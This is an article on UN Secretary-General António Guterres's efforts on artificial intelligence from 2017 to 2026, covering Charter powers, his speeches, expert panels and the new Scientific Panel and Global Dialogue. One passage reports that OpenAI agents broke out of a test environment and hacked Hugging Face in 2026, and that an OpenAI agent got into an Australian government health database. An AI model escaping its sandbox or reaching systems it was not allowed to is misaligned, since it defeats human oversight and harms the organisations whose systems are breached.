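# António Guterres on artificial intelligence, from 2017 to his final General Assembly address in 2026

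## The office of Secretary-General and what it can do about AI

António Guterres is a Portuguese politician and diplomat who has been Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) since 1 January 2017. He was prime minister of Portugal from 1995 to 2002 and later spent ten years as UN High Commissioner for Refugees (World Economic Forum, 2016). His second five-year term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. He raised artificial intelligence (AI) in his first address to the UN General Assembly, in 2017, and made it a main theme of his last, in September 2026. In the years between, he gathered expert advice, pressed governments for an agreement, and helped to set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, but he had no power to order any of this.

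### What the Charter allows

The UN's 193 member states make its decisions. Each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Security Council, which deals with peace and security, has 15 members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats and can veto decisions. The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat, the UN's staff. The United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, divides power among these bodies and gives the Secretary-General only a small share.

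Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter defines the office in five short articles. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so any permanent member can block a candidate. The Secretary-General is the UN's "chief administrative officer", hires its staff under rules the Assembly sets, reports every year on its work, and carries out other tasks the main UN bodies assign. Neither the Secretary-General nor the staff may take instructions from a government. Article 99 adds one political power, allowing the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that, in his opinion, may threaten international peace and security.

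doc.surf's *Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter* records that Guterres invoked Article 99 in 2023 over the war in Gaza, and that Kofi Annan, a predecessor, had reservations about a power that can draw an administrator into politics. The article lets the Secretary-General bring a matter to the Security Council, but what happens next depends on the Council's members. It has limited importance for AI, because Article 98 already gives the Secretary-General a place in Council meetings. In November 2026 Guterres told an open debate of the Council that AI was reshaping economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

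Those five articles leave out much of the job. The United Nations' description of the role emphasizes "good offices", meaning public and private steps to stop disputes from starting or spreading. It also says that a Secretary-General would fail by ignoring member states' concerns, but must sometimes disagree with them openly. In practice, a Secretary-General has two tools that need no vote: convening people, by asking experts for advice or inviting ministers and company heads to a meeting, and speaking publicly. On 16 September 2026, for example, Guterres told reporters that runaway AI was one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

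The Secretary-General cannot legislate, and for the most part neither can the General Assembly, which under Article 10 of the Charter may only make recommendations to states. Security Council decisions do bind states, and the Council could in principle order measures on AI if it found a threat to peace. That would take nine votes and no veto, and the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, both have a veto. The Secretary-General also cannot raise taxes. The Assembly approves the UN's budget by a two-thirds majority and decides what each member pays.

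The Secretary-General has less influence over companies than over states, because companies are not members of the UN and have no duties under its Charter. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. A Secretary-General who wants a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) to behave differently therefore has to persuade either the company or the government that regulates it. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres said that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons" and that the UN and other post-war institutions were not adequately equipped for this shift, as allAfrica (2026) reported.

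### From a speech to an institution

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) is one body that grew out of this work. Its 40 experts assess the evidence about AI for all member states. The resolution that founded it came almost eight years after Guterres's first speech about AI.

A Secretary-General can easily give a speech about AI, but it leads to nothing unless governments take up the subject, which they have no obligation to do. In 2017 Guterres told the Assembly that AI was "a game changer" for development that might also have a dramatic effect on jobs, global security and the fabric of societies. He repeated the passage in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

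Guterres next sought expert advice, convening the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) in 2023. Such a group can fail if its members disagree, or if they agree on something that no government wants. If it succeeds, it produces a report, as the Advisory Body did in September 2024, but governments have no obligation to act on a report either. Williams (2022), a UN budget official, explains in the briefing *Drafting of General Assembly Resolutions on Budgetary Matters* that when the Assembly "takes note of" a report by the Secretary-General, it neither approves nor disapproves. The phrase means that members have seen the report and finished dealing with it.

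States then negotiate, and for the Scientific Panel they did so twice. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI, in which they decided to create the Panel and a recurring meeting open to every member state, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). In the summer of 2025 they negotiated the terms. Talks can collapse at this stage, but more often they narrow the text, as happened here. In June 2025 the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the commitments in the Compact. By 17 July the fourth revision
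 limited the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue themselves to that domain, and the final text kept the limit. The Panel therefore has no mandate to study AI in war, one of the dangers Guterres has talked about most.

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The UN calls this consensus. States can dislike parts of a text and still allow consensus, but any one of them can break it by asking for a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, reports that about 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. Another text considered that morning, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, went to a vote and passed with only the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General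 Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A vote rarely kills a resolution with broad support, but the UN guide argues for avoiding votes because states are free to ignore a resolution, and those that did not vote for it are less likely to carry it out. Sponsors therefore have a reason to weaken a text until nobody objects.

Appointments to the panel can also stall. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. This process gives the Secretary-General real influence over who sits on the panel, but member states can refuse or delay the list.

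Money shapes the text of a resolution from the start. Under the Assembly's rule 153, members may not vote on a resolution that would cost money until their budget committee, the Fifth Committee, has examined the cost. Williams warned drafters that even the words "Requests the Secretary-General to" may need costing. Drafters can avoid new spending by asking for the work "within existing resources", though this can leave a new, legally established institution with very little money or staff. The Assembly did this for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Secretariat supports both with the staff and funds it already has, and states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public.

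The Assembly can still decide not to continue the two bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session. That session opens in September 2027, more than eight months after Guterres leaves office.

### Resolutions, compacts, treaties and pledges

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, except on a few internal matters such as the UN's regular budget and elections to its councils, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*. They do bind the UN's own staff. Every resolution is a mandate for the Secretariat, according to UNITAR, the UN's training institute. The Assembly can therefore oblige Guterres to organise a meeting on AI, but not oblige any government to act on what it hears there.

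At the AI Action Summit in 2025, Guterres said the Global Digital Compact had "established the first universal agreement on the governance of AI", according to the United Nations' *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*. The agreement is universal in that the whole UN membership adopted it. Despite its name, the Compact is legally an annex to a General Assembly resolution, the Pact for the Future, and binds states no more than other resolutions do. It has added political weight because governments negotiated it for a summit and can expect others to quote it back at them.

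A treaty creates legal duties, but only for the states that ratify it, each through its own domestic procedures. Guterres wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

At the other end, a company or government can make a voluntary pledge. In a July 2026 speech, Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge, asking companies, among other things, to run child-specific safety tests on any system that children can reach. A pledge doesn't require negotiation among 193 governments and can start the same day, but it has no legal force, and companies can decline to sign without breaking any rule.

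The proposal Guterres is ending his term with does not fit neatly into any of these. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation" but something countries could use to build up their own safety systems, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That makes the proposal easier to accept, but leaves open what the independent overseers could do if a government or a company ignored them.

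### The agencies already at work

Other UN agencies were already working on AI when Guterres took it up. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telecommunications and coordinates the use of radio frequencies, runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva and publishes a survey of AI governance, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In 2021, three years before the Global Digital Compact, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture (UNESCO) got its member states to adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not a treaty.

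Neither organisation takes orders from the Secretary-General. Both are specialized agencies, which under the Charter are set up by their own agreements among governments and have their own members, budgets and elected heads. The UN may recommend ways to coordinate their work. The Secretary-General also chairs a board that brings together the heads of all UN agencies, funds and programmes twice a year, but chairing it gives no authority over them.

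The Global Dialogue, one of the main products of Guterres's term, relies on ITU and UNESCO, whose leaders he does not choose. The two agencies jointly coordinate the secretariat that supports it, working with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which, unlike them, is part of the UN Secretariat. The Assembly also scheduled the first Dialogue back-to-back with AI for Good. These arrangements were sensible because there was no new money and the agencies already had staff and an audience.

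### A timeline

Most of the dated events fall in the last four years of Guterres's tenure. Johnson's chronology for UN News, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, has no entries between 2017 and 2023.

- September 2017: Guterres raises AI in his first address to the General Assembly.
- 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt their recommendation on AI ethics.
- 2023: Guterres convenes the Advisory Body.
- September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes its final report, and member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
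- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly establishes the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- June 2026: The Scientific Panel warns that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- 22 September 2026: Guterres gives his final address to the Assembly and, as Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, reported for Reuters, again calls for global oversight of AI risks.
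- 23 November 2026: In Barbados he asks states to develop a risk management framework within a year.
- 24 November 2026: He tells the Security Council that humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions.

### Four tests of a legacy

Four questions help to judge whether each body or proposal will last. They are more useful than counting speeches, summits and signatures, which is easy but gives little evidence of durability.

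1. Does it have a mandate? Something that exists only because a Secretary-General invited people can end when he leaves. A task that member states have written into a resolution outlives him, at least until they review it.
2. Does it have money? A share of the regular budget, which members are obliged to pay, is worth far more than borrowed staff and the hope of donations. This matters more than usual now that Washington has cut its funding to the UN.
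3. Do the leading AI powers take part? That means above all the United States and China, and the companies based there. Attendance is weak evidence: for the Barbados summit the UN announced a senior American diplomat and expected Chinese experts. Voting for a text, or sharing information about a dangerous system, would count for more.
4. Has it changed what anyone does? This is the hardest to show, because a company that starts to report its accidents may be obeying a law at home or reassuring its customers. The evidence to look for is a government or a developer that acted differently and whose reasons trace back to the UN.

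## Putting AI on the agenda in speeches, 2017 to early 2026

Every September, the Secretary-General addresses the General Assembly just before the General Debate, a week of speeches by presidents, prime ministers and other delegates. The address sets the tone for the debate, according to *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) from Digital Watch, a policy tracker run by Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats. Guterres raised AI in this address in 2017 and returned to the subject in later addresses, in the Security Council and at summits.

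| Occasion | Main worry about AI | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, September 2017 | Jobs and the social fabric | A discussion at the UN among states, companies, civil society and academics |
| General Assembly, September 2018 | Weapons that choose their own targets, and the arms races they could start | That leaders contain the dangers and keep the benefits |
| General Assembly, early 2020 | Rapid development of AI, alongside lost jobs, fake news and a divided digital world | Cooperation between governments, companies and civil society |
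| General Assembly, September 2021 | AI in weapons, alongside cyberattacks that start wars | Legal frameworks |
| Security Council, July 2023 | Governments without the skills to oversee AI | A new UN entity for monitoring and governance |
| General Assembly, September 2023 | The dangers of generative AI | An agency like the one for atomic energy |
| General Assembly, September 2024 | The power of a few companies, and a world split into rival technological blocs | Governance that includes every country, starting from the Global Digital Compact |
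| Security Council, September 2025 | AI's influence on peace and security | Responsible use |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | A few countries and billionaires deciding AI's future | Cooperation through the UN |

### Two sentences in 2017

Guterres spoke about AI before he raised it at the General Assembly. In June 2017, five months after taking office, he recorded *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017). In it, he mentioned his background in engineering, said that AI was advancing at "warp speed" and promised to promote global cooperation on it.

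Guterres gave AI two sentences in his first address to the Assembly, on 19 September 2017. In the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), he goes through seven "threats and tests": nuclear weapons, terrorism, unresolved wars, climate change, inequality, the dark side of innovation, and migration, which he said he did not regard as a threat. AI came up under the sixth, between the dark web and genetic engineering, with one sentence on its benefits and one on its risks. He spent more time on cyber threats.

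He delivered this passage in French, so the well-known English quotation is slightly misleading. "Game changer" is from the English version; in French he called AI "une nouvelle donnée", roughly "a new factor". The English version also has AI affecting "global security", but he said "la société mondiale", or "global society". In the original 2017 speech, he warned about work and social cohesion but said nothing about AI and war. He used the English text when he quoted himself in Geneva in July 2026.

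In the 2017 text, he did not mention weapons that choose targets, the power of AI companies, or AI as a danger to humanity's survival, all of which later became major themes of his. He did say that eight men owned as much as half of humanity, but he was discussing inequality and did not connect it to AI.

Guterres's request was also modest. Switching to Spanish, he told the Assembly that governments and international organisations were not ready for the new technologies and that traditional regulation no longer worked. He offered the UN as a place where states, companies, civil society and academics could discuss what to do, but did not say what they should agree on or by when.

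### Weapons and cyberattacks, 2018 to 2021

A year later he linked AI to war. He opened his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018) by describing a world suffering from "Trust Deficit Disorder". He later called new technology one of the "epochal challenges" of the time, according to Ynetnews' *UN chief warns of technology's 'serious dangers'*. Xinhua (2018) reported that he described the weaponization of AI as a growing concern and warned that weapons able to select and attack a target on their own could trigger new arms races.

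By then Guterres also listed disinformation among the harms of technology in general, together with lost jobs, terrorism and cybercrime. This was four years before chatbots made convincing fake text easy to produce. Digital Watch's *References to digital policy made by the UN Secretary General* (2021) quotes him in the same speech crediting AI with connecting people across languages and helping doctors make better diagnoses. He had already set up a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018, which he described as a platform for dialogue among "all key actors". It covered digital technology as a whole, including AI.

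In early 2020 he told the Assembly that "four horsemen" threatened the world's future, including the dark side of the digital world. CADE's *UN Secretary-General addresses the ‘dark side of the digital world’*, a short account from a civil-society project, reports that he listed job losses from automation, terrorists' misuse of cyberspace, cybercrime, fake news, the rapid development of AI and the spread of autonomous weapons. He also wanted companies, civil society and governments to work together against digital fragmentation, the splitting of the internet into separate national or regional systems.

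In September 2021, Guterres again raised the use of AI in weapons. He predicted that any future major confrontation would begin with a massive cyberattack and asked, "Where are the legal frameworks to address this?", according to The Washington Times (2021). This went further than his 2017 offer of a forum, because governments must write legal frameworks. But he put it as a question, and it was about cyberwar at least as much as AI.

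### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 18 July 2023, the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, under the United Kingdom's presidency. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records it as a briefing with two experts and no vote. AP reported that one speaker, a former OpenAI executive who had become a competitor, told the Council that AI's unpredictability and potential for misuse could threaten international peace.

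Guterres made a more definite request than in earlier years. Ratopati's *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence* reports that he described a new UN entity that would help set up and run internationally agreed mechanisms for monitoring and governing AI. Part of his reasoning was that governments and security bodies had a large skills gap on AI, and the entity would gather expertise and make it available to all of them. It could also support research on AI tools for development. As a first step, he was convening the Advisory Body.

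In September 2023 he told the Assembly that AI was now "on everyone's lips — a subject of both awe and fear", and suggested that leaders consider an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Until then, his warnings about AI had mostly been about what armies, criminals or employers might do with it. In 2023 he also asked who would be competent to supervise it.

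### Power and existential threats

On 24 September 2024, two days after member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, Guterres told the General Assembly that the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI, were "two existential threats" adding to the world's uncertainty. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes the passage.

Among AI researchers, "existential" usually refers to human extinction or a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Guterres seems to have meant something broader by "existential threat". His reasons were that AI would change "virtually everything we know", from work and education to culture and politics, and that nobody could say whether it was leading to more freedom or more conflict. Those reasons do not support reading the phrase as a prediction of extinction.

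In the same address, Guterres made an argument about power that he had not made in 2017. The Star (2024) reported him saying that a handful of companies and individuals already had great influence over AI, and according to Digital Watch he complained that they lacked adequate oversight. He also warned of a "Great Fracture", a world with separate internets and separate economies, if countries did not manage AI together. Both arguments supported a role for the UN, since somebody would have to represent everyone outside those few companies and bring rival blocs together to negotiate. He welcomed the Compact and the Assembly's resolutions on AI and asked states to build on them.

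States did build on them, and by September 2025 the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue existed on paper. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* paraphrases Guterres as telling the Assembly that month that technology must be "our servant, not our master". A day later, in a Security Council debate, he was more positive about AI than in his Assembly speeches of 2018 and 2021. According to Euronews' *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms* (2025), he said that AI could help to anticipate food shortages and displacement and to clear mines, and that the real question was how states would shape its influence on peace and security.

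The United States used that debate to oppose every multilateral initiative to govern AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nine months earlier, in December 2024, the Council had held another briefing on AI while the United States held its presidency. Between the two meetings, the White House changed hands and the United States, the most important country in Guterres's audience, reversed its position, while his message about international cooperation on AI hardly changed.

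In February 2026 Guterres went to New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the first in its series held in a developing country. According to UN India (2026), he said that neither a handful of countries nor "a few billionaires" should decide AI's future. He had previously referred to companies and individuals. "Billionaires" made the complaint more personal, and it suited a host country that wanted a larger say. He again called for cooperation through the United Nations, and he could now cite what the General Assembly had created the year before.

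### How many leaders mentioned AI

At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres said that in 2017 "only two other leaders even uttered the words" artificial intelligence. He had made the same claim in September 2023. AP reported during the 2023 session that three speakers had brought up AI in the 2017 General Debate, which is close to his count.

The agreement between Guterres's figure and AP's is weaker than it looks. The numbers match exactly if AP's three include Guterres, but he was off by one if all three are national leaders. AP did not explain how it had counted, and it published its figure a week after he made his claim, so the two may not be independent. A better test would be to search the speeches themselves. The University of Birmingham's *UN Speeches* has searchable transcripts of General Debate speeches by every member state since 1946. The result would still depend on the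 search term, because a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss leaders who talked only about robots or automation.

Digital Watch's *United Nations General Assembly* (2017) names cybercrime, violent extremism and the benefits of new technologies as main digital themes of that year's debate. The European Union, for example, wanted online companies to develop automatic deletion of extremist content. Guterres was therefore early in raising AI, and very few others did so.

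Later counts come from different people using different methods. For 2023, AP reported that more than 20 speakers talked about AI, while Digital Watch found AI in 39 speeches (*AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*). The figures for 2022 and 2026 come from the Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman, in remarks closing the 2026 debate, as reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

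| General Debate | Speakers or delegations that raised AI | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | AP |
| 2022 | 5 | Rahman, in Xinhua |
| 2023 | More than 20 | AP |
| 2023 | 39 | Digital Watch |
| 2026 | 128 of 194 | Rahman, in Xinhua |

Rahman added that more delegations spoke about AI in 2026 than about climate change or human rights. Diplo's figures for 2025 count arguments rather than delegations. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) identified 1,281 distinct arguments in the leaders' speeches, of which 297 were about AI or other digital issues. A single speech can contain several arguments, so these figures are not directly comparable with counts of delegations.

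The two figures for 2023 suggest that all of these numbers are approximate. The upward trend is still clear, since no plausible difference in method could explain a rise from five to 128. A count of mentions is also a poor measure of how much attention AI received. In 2023, 94 speakers raised some digital subject, but all digital subjects together made up only about 2.5% of the words spoken.

Mentioning AI also did not mean endorsing anything Guterres proposed. In 2025, Guyana's speaker talked about building a very large data centre. Israel's speaker offered Arab and Muslim countries access to Israeli technology, including AI, in return for cooperation. Barbados's speaker complained that a well-known commercial AI platform had tried to withhold historical details about the island's slave code. Nigeria's speaker said that AI should stand for "Africa included". All of these would count as mentions,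 but only some concern rules for AI, let alone rules made at the UN.

### How much of the rise was his doing

The timing suggests that Guterres was not the main reason more speakers began to raise AI. He raised it repeatedly between 2017 and 2022, but the number of speakers who did so rose only from three to five. Ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the number was between 20 and 39. Digital Watch attributed the jump mainly to ChatGPT, which seems the best explanation.

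The number of countries raising digital issues at the UN General Assembly almost doubled in the five years to 2022, according to eTrade for all's *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022), an analysis by Diplo. Very few leaders chose to talk about AI in that period. The American speech in 2018 and the Chinese speech in 2019 left out digital issues altogether, according to Digital Watch's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly’s 74th session*, although in 2019 Slovenia quoted an estimate that AI would do as much as 80% of future work.

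Others were also warning about AI in 2023. In May, hundreds of technology leaders and scientists, including OpenAI's chief executive, warned of "the risk of extinction from AI". By September, Britain was preparing its AI Safety Summit, the European Union was working on regulation, and American senators had just met technology executives in private. A prime minister who mentioned AI that month could have got the idea from any of these, or from using a chatbot, rather than from Guterres.

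By 2026, governments affected by AI incidents did not need the Secretary-General to tell them that AI was a problem. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, describes the background to that year's debate. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During the debate itself, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

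Guterres can more plausibly claim that the UN was better prepared than it would otherwise have been. When governments became interested, he already had a technology policy chief and five years of experience with panels on digital questions. In September 2023 he was about to appoint the Advisory Body and expected preliminary recommendations by the end of the year, a timetable AP called "warp speed, by U.N. standards". Without the earlier speeches and committees, a new initiative on AI might have taken longer to organise, though nobody can measure how much longer.

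### The charge of repetition

Guterres arguably repeated himself and kept his warnings too general. In 2026 he was still quoting the passage from 2017 and telling the story about the two other leaders that he had told in 2023. He called machines that take human lives "morally repugnant" in 2018 and again in July 2026. In 2024, and twice in 2026, he spoke of a "handful" of companies or countries in charge of AI. His 2017 address contained no standard that a developer could meet or fail, and calling AI an existential threat in 2024 gave ministers no guidance on which systems to test, or for what.

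After the 2025 debate, Guterres told UN staff at a closed meeting that governments wanted the UN to do more on AI and climate. He said little about peace and security, and some staff thought he was out of touch, according to *Sobre la paz y seguridad en la Asamblea General de la ONU* (2025), a survey of the debate by Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars. In the debate, 151 speakers had mentioned Gaza or Palestine, and 106 countries had mentioned Ukraine. The UN was also short of money, and its officials had feared that the United States, its largest donor, would leave. From the point of view of these critics, AI was a subject on which Guterres could sound hopeful while the UN was failing at its main job.

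The reply to the first complaint is that setting an agenda is most of what a Secretary-General can do, and that it takes repetition because the leaders in the hall change from year to year. Guterres's requests also became more specific, from a conversation in 2017 to legal frameworks in 2021 and a new institution in 2023. They still contained little detail, but 193 governments have to negotiate the detail anyway, and a finished plan from him would give each of them something to reject.

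That defence is weaker after September 2025. The American delegation discussed AI at the Security Council, as Guterres had long wanted governments to do, but rejected the kind of governance he was proposing.

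## Gathering expert advice on what to build

In his speeches, Guterres asked for new institutions but left two groups of experts to work out most of what they would do. The first was a panel on digital technology in general, and the second, formed five years later, was the Advisory Body on AI. In between, he published a policy plan called the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and created the post of technology envoy.

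### The digital cooperation panel, 2018 to 2019

In July 2018, Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and gave it nine months to propose better ways for governments, companies, academics and civil society to work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates, of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, co-chaired the 20-member panel. The other members included ministers from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, the chief executive of Oxfam GB, the economist Jean Tirole, and Vinton Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at Google. The donors who paid for the work included the Ford Foundation and the governments of China and Switzerland.

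The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation published *The Age of Digital Interdependence* in June 2019. Only one of its 11 recommendations was mainly about AI. The panel wanted designers to make the decisions of autonomous systems explainable, and humans to be accountable for how they use such systems. It also wanted audits and certification schemes to check AI against engineering and ethical standards, but did not name an auditor. The members wrote that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

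On the question of what to build, the panel offered three designs and did not choose between them:

- **An expanded Internet Governance Forum.** The Forum is a yearly UN meeting that discusses internet policy but decides nothing. The panel suggested adding a unit to draft policies that others could adopt, and a help desk for governments.
- **Networks of specialists.** Groups like those that maintain the internet's technical standards would write voluntary norms, which governments could later turn into law.
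- **A "digital commons".** Different organisations would each lead work on one problem, such as AI in health care, and report to an annual meeting that gave guidance but made no rules.

None of the three designs could have compelled a company or a government to do anything. The panel chose this approach because work on values, standards and certification could start at once, whereas the World Trade Organization had gone more than two decades without brokering an agreement on e-commerce. The panel asked Guterres to consult on the designs, aiming for a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" in time for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

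### The Roadmap and the technology envoy

Guterres responded on 11 June 2020 with his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, a report to the General Assembly. He wrote that developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI, and that there were more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles with no overall coordination between them.

eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap* ranks his promises by the strength of their wording. "I will establish" introduced a coalition on digital inclusion. The weaker "I intend to" introduced a technology envoy, due in 2021, and an advisory body on AI. The advisory body took more than three years to appear.

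Guterres was considering an envoy before the panel reported. He mentioned the possibility in a strategy on new technologies in September 2018, two months after appointing the panel. The panel's members wrote that they understood he might create the post, and suggested that an envoy could look out for emerging problems, coordinate the UN's scattered work on technology and advise him.

In January 2021 Guterres chose Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a long-serving UN official from Chile who had worked in his executive office, as his first envoy on technology. His main task was to carry out the Roadmap, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*. Days later Guterres put him on leave while UN investigators examined complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, as Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over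 harassment inquiry* (2021) reported. Hochschild denied wrongdoing, and Guterres's spokesman said Guterres had not known about the complaints when he made the appointment.

Some member states also criticised Hochschild's limited experience of technology and the lack of transparency in the selection, according to *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) in PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. Three months before the appointment, a network of civil society groups had written to Guterres asking for expertise and an open process. For the rest of 2021 an acting envoy, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, led the office, which had three other staff and was funded mainly by donations from European countries and foundations.

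Guterres named a permanent successor, Amandeep Singh Gill, on 10 June 2022, according to *Amandeep Gill*, a profile by the digital awards programme WSA. Gill had jointly run the secretariat of the 2018 panel, so he knew the subject and the earlier advice. The gap of almost 17 months probably helps to explain why the advisory body on AI was late. It cannot fully explain the delay, because Guterres took another 16 months to launch the body, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time.

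### The idea of an AI agency

A reporter asked Guterres at a press briefing on online disinformation on 12 June 2023 whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. He answered that a summit needed serious preparation first and that he would create an advisory body. He added that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites (transcript in Guterres, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). Asked to expand, he said that the IAEA was solid and knowledge-based and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Only member states could create an AI equivalent.

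Guterres was backing a proposal that some AI executives had already made, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). OpenAI had said that such a body could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check that developers complied with safety standards and track the use of computing power. OpenAI's chief executive had recently met the UN's senior managers. Guterres was less specific. In the same briefing, he doubted that detailed rules could work for such a fast-changing technology, because norms agreed today would "probably be outdated tomorrow".

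Five weeks later, Guterres (2023) widened the idea in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcoming calls for a UN entity modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA inspects, ICAO sets safety standards that national regulators apply, and the climate panel assesses research and has no power over anyone. A government could therefore support a new entity without agreeing to inspections.

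In that speech he also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, people could move AI tools around the world with very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. The first two reasons are arguments against copying the IAEA, whose inspectors need to be able to find and count nuclear material.

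### The Advisory Body, 2023 to 2024

Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for a term of 12 months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, whom he selected from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The nominations came from governments and from a public call open to anyone else. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Gill was also a member, and his office housed the small staff, with donors again covering the costs.

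The members were to analyse the options for governing AI internationally by the end of 2023 and submit a second report by 31 August 2024. The second report could include detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". But the terms of reference also required them to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left little room for an inspectorate.

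In their interim report of December 2023, the advisers set out five principles for AI governance: it should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop together with data governance, rest on cooperation between governments and other groups, and follow the UN Charter and human rights law. They also listed the functions that international governance might need, but put off the choice of institution. They then gathered more than 250 written submissions, held 18 specialist discussions with over 500 experts, and met with governments and other groups more than 40 times.

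The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members said the report represented a "majority consensus", meaning they broadly agreed with it but did not each endorse every point.

The advisers' best evidence was a comparison of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles of the G20 group of large economies and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, had joined none. If the main problem is that most governments are left out, the obvious remedy is an institution that every country can join, rather than an agency to inspect a few developers, which would address a different problem.

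### Why the experts did not recommend an agency

The Advisory Body decided against recommending an agency for the time being. Its members wrote that the case for one with powers to report, monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also limited themselves to near-term risks and opportunities, and to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

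Instead, they proposed several lighter functions: scientific assessment, regular discussion among governments, common standards, and help for countries that lack skills or computing power. A small office in the Secretariat would connect these functions. It could borrow staff from other parts of the UN and use existing budget procedures, whereas an agency would require states to negotiate a founding agreement from scratch.

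The political argument was sound, because an agency that the leading AI powers refused to join would inspect very little, and the members had spent months talking to governments. Their statement that nobody had made the case for an agency is less convincing, because Guterres had asked them to examine it. They listed what a future agency might do, including setting safety standards, monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace, investigating incidents and verifying that states kept their obligations. But they did not estimate its cost or plan how to create it in stages.

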